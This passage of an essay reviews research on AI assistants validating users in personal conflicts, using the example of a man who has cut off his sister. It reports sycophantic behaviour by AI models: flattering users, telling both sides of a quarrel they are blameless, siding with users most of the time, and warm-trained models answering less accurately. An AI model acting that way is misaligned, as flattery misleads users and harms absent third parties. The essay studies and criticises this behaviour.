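If the assistant endorses the cut-off, Tom will probably feel understood. Judging by Cheng and colleagues' live chats, he would also feel more in the right, and less willing to make up with Ruth, than if it had disagreed. Agreement is less worrying when compared with a neutral reply, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that it didn't make people blame the other person more. But it did make them expect a later talk with someone close to take more effort, especially when that person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. Tom might put off ringing his brother, who saw what happened at the party. Nobody has checked whether people in Tom's position stay estranged for longer.

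Researchers know least about the accepting reply, because no experiment has tested it by itself with an AI. Human listeners who offered only comfort made people feel less alone but didn't reduce their distress. Tom might also mistake sympathy for approval, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did with neutral replies. But he might calm down enough to reconsider.

The best evidence for the questioning reply also comes from human listeners, who made speakers' attitudes slightly less extreme without arguing. Those conversations were about public policy, and nobody has run the same test with an AI that asks open questions about a family quarrel. Questions can also uncover what a user has left out. If Ruth has belittled Tom for twenty years, the missing thank-you isn't really why he blocked her, and only the questioning reply is likely to bring this out.

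The reply that disagrees with Tom should make him more willing to contact Ruth, but he would like the assistant less and might close the app. Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes all came from people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, so those results are a poor guide to what happens if Tom is right.

### Judgement, and the standard for human company

One argument for limits is that Tom is making a serious decision with an adviser who has heard only his side. He could lose years with his sister if the assistant wrongly encourages him, but only a few days if it wrongly asks him to wait.

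A chat that changes someone's opinion doesn't always change what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed people's behaviour when the outcome had real stakes for them. Advice didn't significantly change their confidence either, which averaged 82.7 after AI advice, 83.4 after human advice and 78.7 with no advice. The argument from distorted judgement is therefore strongest when a person is already close to acting, as Tom is, and the act is hard to undo.

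A second worry is that an undemanding AI listener makes other people seem like hard work. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on quarrels, told Stanford University that AI "makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people", and that such friction can be productive. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, a 2025 analysis of companion design, adds that these relationships have no natural endpoint, such as a friend moving away or getting fed up. The paper presents its links between such traits and harm as hypotheses for others to test. The three-week trial partly supports this worry, because it linked the agreeing AI to lower satisfaction with social contact, but not to less contact.

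### A self-image built on agreement

Philosophers have raised concerns about a slower kind of harm. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, starts from the fact that people learn who they are partly from how others react to them. Someone may conclude that he is funny because people laugh at his jokes, or come to believe that he is stubborn because others call him that.

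An AI companion reacts too, but it is a poor source of this kind of knowledge because it is highly agreeable and its only information comes from the user. If Tom describes himself as easy-going, the companion can't watch him at a family dinner or ask Ruth whether she agrees. Leuenberger also points out that companions tend not to respond to cruelty with anger or self-defence, so users who are cruel to one may not recognise their behaviour as cruel.

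This could affect values as well as self-image. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* argues that people's relationships largely define their values, concerns and interests. The paper is about chatbots that imitate particular people, but this premise applies to relationships in general. If Tom talks most often with a companion that praises him for standing firm, he may come to care more about firmness and less about forgiveness.

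There is little evidence for this argument so far. Experiments on identity shift are consistent with it, but they used human audiences rather than AI, and the three-week trial found no clear effect on how people rated themselves. Three weeks may be too short to change how people see themselves, so the argument remains plausible but has not been properly tested.

Leuenberger also sees benefits in talking about oneself to a patient listener. It can prompt reflection, as a diary can, and may even expose self-deception. Users can also try out sides of themselves they would be embarrassed to show anyone else. These benefits come from the assistant's attention and lack of judgement, and don't require it to endorse anything. Her argument therefore supports limiting how much an assistant agrees with users much more than how accepting it is of them.

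### What users enjoy and what they would approve

People may like a reply when they get it but later wish it had been different. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. In the paper's own experiments, however, participants gave lower ratings to an assistant built to put accuracy ahead of agreement.

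That contrast doesn't prove that what users enjoy differs from what they would approve of on reflection. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on one set of tasks and users' ratings on another, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The people in Anthropic's logs who regretted sending messages Claude had written are better evidence, because they looked back and disapproved. But they are a small group who chose to come back and say so. A direct test would be to show users their old conversations a few months later and ask which replies they were glad to have had.

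Commercial pressure could keep the gap open. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, borrow the idea of "cruel optimism" from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant, who used it for attachments to things that promise happiness but stand in its way. They argue that companion apps work like this in three ways:

- Constant affirmation makes users want to come back, and can become their main way of managing their emotions.
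- The company controls the relationship and can change the character or add charges, while only the user can get hurt.
- Time with the app can replace time with people, so users lose practice at the harder parts of friendship.

Muldoon and Parke call the underlying problem the engagement–wellbeing paradox, in which a company earns more from a lonely user who stays than from one who makes friends and leaves. They cite an estimate that companion apps earn about three US cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could increase this fivefold. They also worry that companions with stereotypically feminine characters, which are always attentive and never need anything, could teach users to expect the same of women.

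Muldoon and Parke's argument is theoretical, and they say the pattern doesn't affect every user. They also leave out general-purpose assistants, which most people who confide in AI use and whose makers have different incentives. Some of the practices they criticise have nothing to do with agreement. One user had to pay to hear a voice message from their companion, and an app could charge for that without telling Tom he was right about Ruth. Their critique makes a better case for regulating how these companies earn money than for making companions disagree more.

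### Adults may choose their company

Limiting an AI assistant's validation for the user's own good looks paternalistic when the user has knowingly chosen it. Nobody would stop someone from calling a friend who always takes their side, and some people want the same from AI. The title of Caddy (2026), *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, comes from a user who recognises the flattery and likes it anyway.

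This objection is persuasive when the user has chosen flattery. Most users haven't, since they use the developer's default style. People in the political experiments also thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased. Tom asked for support, which may mean comfort, and he may not know that the assistant would say much the same to Ruth. In 25% of cases in Naveed and Fain's tests, a GPT model with no special instructions told both parties to the same quarrel that they weren't at fault.

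Ruth also has a stake in the reply, though she had no say in it. An adult's right to enjoy flattery is a good reason to let him ask for it, but a much weaker reason for an assistant to help him misjudge someone else.

### Some people need acceptance

Suppose Ruth left Tom out of her thanks because he had brought his boyfriend. He may have spent years hearing that something is wrong with him. If an assistant answers his distress with probing questions, he could feel that he has to justify himself again, as he has had to with relatives. People with few friends, or with experiences that others find shocking, may have no one else to talk to.

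The usual reply is that an assistant can accept Tom's feelings and identity without endorsing what he did to Ruth. This is true but incomplete, because Tom may also need to hear that there was nothing wrong with bringing his boyfriend. That is endorsement, but it is warranted, so it isn't sycophancy. A sensible limit would therefore apply only to endorsement without good grounds, and would leave the assistant free to agree firmly when it has them.

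No study has settled whether isolated people gain more from pure validation than others do. The three-week trial gave no sign that isolated people are unusually easy to harm, but that doesn't show that they benefit.

### Whose values does the assistant bring?

The disagreeing reply assumes that people should try to repair a family relationship before ending it. Many people believe this, but others may not, such as those whose families used loyalty to excuse abuse, or those from cultures where a public slight is much more serious than it would be at a party in London. An assistant that challenges Tom's decision may be teaching him its developer's view of families.

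The research has this problem too. In an earlier version of their article, Cheng and colleagues say their human comparison probably reflects American norms, because it came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. A developer who trained a model to match those replies would export American ideas about when to apologise.

Users can also find it intrusive when a chatbot challenges them. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how chatbots give feedback, one participant found it strange that the chatbot was "questioning my decision not to vote". Another complained that the chatbot wasn't doing what it had been asked to do.

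But the endorsing reply also expresses values. Saying that Ruth "doesn't deserve a place in your life" treats relationships as something people earn, and Tom may not have thought of them that way before. The accepting and questioning replies do this less, although questions can also steer the user. An assistant can reduce the problem by challenging facts more readily than priorities. It has good reason to ask whether Ruth knew who had done the cooking, and much less reason to tell Tom how much a sister should matter. OpenAI already takes a similar approach in its rules, which say its models should not tell users whether to leave a partner.

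### One standard for millions of people

When friends disagree with someone, they do so in different ways. Tom's brother might tell him to forgive Ruth, while a colleague might tell him he should have done this years ago. If millions of people take their quarrels to the same few assistants, those assistants may push them all in the same direction.

Even a small push could add up. Suppose each conversation moves everyone a fraction *w* of the way from their own view of forgiveness towards the assistant's. After *n* conversations,

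remaining differences between users = original differences × (1 − *w*)ⁿ.

If *w* is 0.1, ten conversations would leave about 35% of the original differences. This assumes that each conversation's effect lasts, but the evidence suggests that most persuasion fades, so the real figure would be much higher.

Naveed and Fain found a hint that pushback can move a group in one direction. In their experiment, 200 people discussed statements calling for stronger content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The accuracy-first assistant, which was instructed to be objective, didn't change opinions more often than the others, but compared with the default, it moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the statements. Because all three statements called for a change, this shift left its users more inclined to keep things as they are.

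If most participants favoured the statements to begin with, an assistant that questioned everyone's reasons would have produced the same result, so it may not reflect bias in the model. Either way, developers who plan to add pushback should check which way it moves people as a group, because they can't see this in single conversations.

Constant agreement, by contrast, tends to leave people's opinions where they are or move them further apart. It preserves variety by leaving every opinion unchallenged, including those based on a mistake. Asking questions seems like a better compromise, because Tom and someone else with a difficult sister could answer the same question and reach opposite decisions.

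### Accepting feelings without endorsing claims

The most obvious middle position is to let the assistant accept any feeling but require grounds before it endorses a claim. This rule is hard to apply because a single sentence often does both. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions' replies in vulnerable conversations, has separate categories for affirming a user's feelings and endorsing a user's beliefs. It classes "Sounds like his priorities are elsewhere", said of a user's partner, as emotional validation, but the sentence also makes a claim about the partner, who is absent from the conversation. A user who was told this would reasonably take it as agreement.

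A developer could set a stricter limit, allowing the assistant to describe Tom's state of mind but not Ruth's. It could say "You must have felt invisible" but not "she clearly takes you for granted." Tom could still infer approval, but the assistant wouldn't be supplying him with new accusations.

### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

The same middle position depends on a model being able to be kind and accurate at once. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers had a model rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on factual and medical questions.

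The warmer models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. All the warmer models except the smallest did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had weaker and less consistent effects.

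Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, which suggested that warmth had caused the damage.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They also trained models on the same kind of conversations with the replies unchanged, a comparison the earlier study lacked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests both teams used.

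| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warmer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, common falsehoods | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Qwen, common falsehoods | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| DeepSeek, common falsehoods | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| Llama, general trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen, general trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek, general trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 |

Training on the original replies damaged the models about as much as training on the warmer ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage came mainly from differences between the training conversations and the tests, and that warmth was not the root cause.

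The comparison with cold models may make warmth look worse than it is, because a cold style may protect accuracy by keeping answers short and direct. But the original replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, and models trained on them may have picked up old mistakes, which would make warmth look better than it is by comparison. Two of Shi and colleagues' three models were also small. Warmth probably reduces accuracy in some models and on some questions, and careless retraining probably accounts for a good part of what the first study found.

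Shi and colleagues then tried matching the tone to the task. They trained models on 4,803 examples that used a direct tone for mathematics, a professional one for medicine, a firm one when users were fishing for agreement and a warm one for emotional support. On a test in which users state a view and the model has to pick an answer, the share of answers in which Llama resisted siding with the user rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, but it still sided with the user about nine times in ten. Without this training, GPT-4o-mini sided with users 89% of the time even with the best of eight prompts.

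Tom's message would be hard for a system like this to handle because it belongs to two categories. He is upset, which calls for warmth, but he is also looking for agreement, which calls for firmness. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but say it is an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

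### Pointing to other people

An assistant can also treat the conversation with Tom as preparation for one with Ruth. Young American adults described something like this in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of how they would like AI to help them cope with emotions. In a conflict, they wanted to express their anger and self-doubt to the AI instead of the other person, and then have it help them work out what to say, but not speak for them.

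This fits the experiment in which people who prepared for a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to have it. But preparation can go wrong if the assistant has already taken a side. One participant in the study of young adults had asked AI for evidence to help explain her feelings to her family. Tom could do the same and go to his sister with a well-organised argument against her.

*Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) tested a chatbot that talks to both members of a couple. Participants said it encouraged them to validate each other's feelings instead of fixating on who was right, and some valued its impartiality. A similar chatbot could hear both Tom's and Ruth's sides of the story. But the findings may not apply to them, because Tom has blocked his sister's number, while couples who join such a study are presumably still speaking to each other.

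### User settings and stricter rules for some users

Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is. This answers the objection about autonomy but doesn't protect people who choose the most agreeable setting. Ibrahim and colleagues propose testing whether warnings or clear descriptions of each style would change what people choose.

Another problem is that users may never realise they have chosen a style when the system learns it from them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalised models became more emotionally affirming, while the effect on their independence of judgement depended on their role. It would be better to let Tom choose how warm, brief or blunt the assistant is, but not whether it invents motives for Ruth.

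The case for stricter limits is strongest for minors, who have less experience of friendship to compare with an AI. In Kim and colleagues' study, the children who preferred the more intimate chatbot were more anxious. The case is also strong for people in crisis. In the warmth experiments, accuracy fell most with sad users, so an assistant may be least accurate with the people who most need a correct answer. If Tom mentioned wanting to hurt himself, the assistant should acknowledge his pain and refuse to endorse any plan to do so, whatever settings he had chosen.

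Rules for special groups would not be enough, though, because the effects in the three-week trial appeared among ordinary adults. Like China's draft rules, such rules would also require companies to monitor users more closely.

### Did any design keep users' trust?

Naveed and Fain ran the most direct recent test of a less agreeable assistant. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic, or gave it no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

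People liked this version of the assistant less than the default and found it the least respectful of all the versions, even though it was instructed to be respectful. On five-point scales, they rated it 3.7 for trust and 3.8 for satisfaction, compared with 4.3 and 4.4 for the default. Making the assistant more sycophantic than the default didn't raise its ratings significantly, so a developer could remove the worst flattery without losing approval.

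The benefits to users are less clear. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 4% with the default, but that is an improvement only if people had been too confident. In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those who used the accuracy-first assistant added the most words, but their final emails were no better.

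Users may trust a balanced chatbot more than one that opposes them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people rated their trust in a balanced chatbot at 5.49 on average, compared with 5.17 for one that reinforced their views and 4.56 for one that opposed them. The opposing chatbot lost some trust by giving in. One participant called it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". If the assistant tells Tom that he has gone too far and then drops the point as soon as he objects, it may annoy him without making him think.

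Flattery does not always increase trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted a very friendly chatbot less when it agreed with them, because it seemed inauthentic.

No design has yet clearly kept users' trust while reducing harm. The balanced chatbot did well on trust, but that doesn't show it improved anyone's judgement. The neutral AI in the three-week trial seemed to do less harm than the agreeing one but left people feeling less understood. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed tone and agreement together, so even their result doesn't show whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the assistant did it. An assistant that told Tom the party sounded painful, asked what Ruth had said and then gave an honest opinion might do better than any of these, but researchers would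 need to compare it with an equally warm one that simply agreed.
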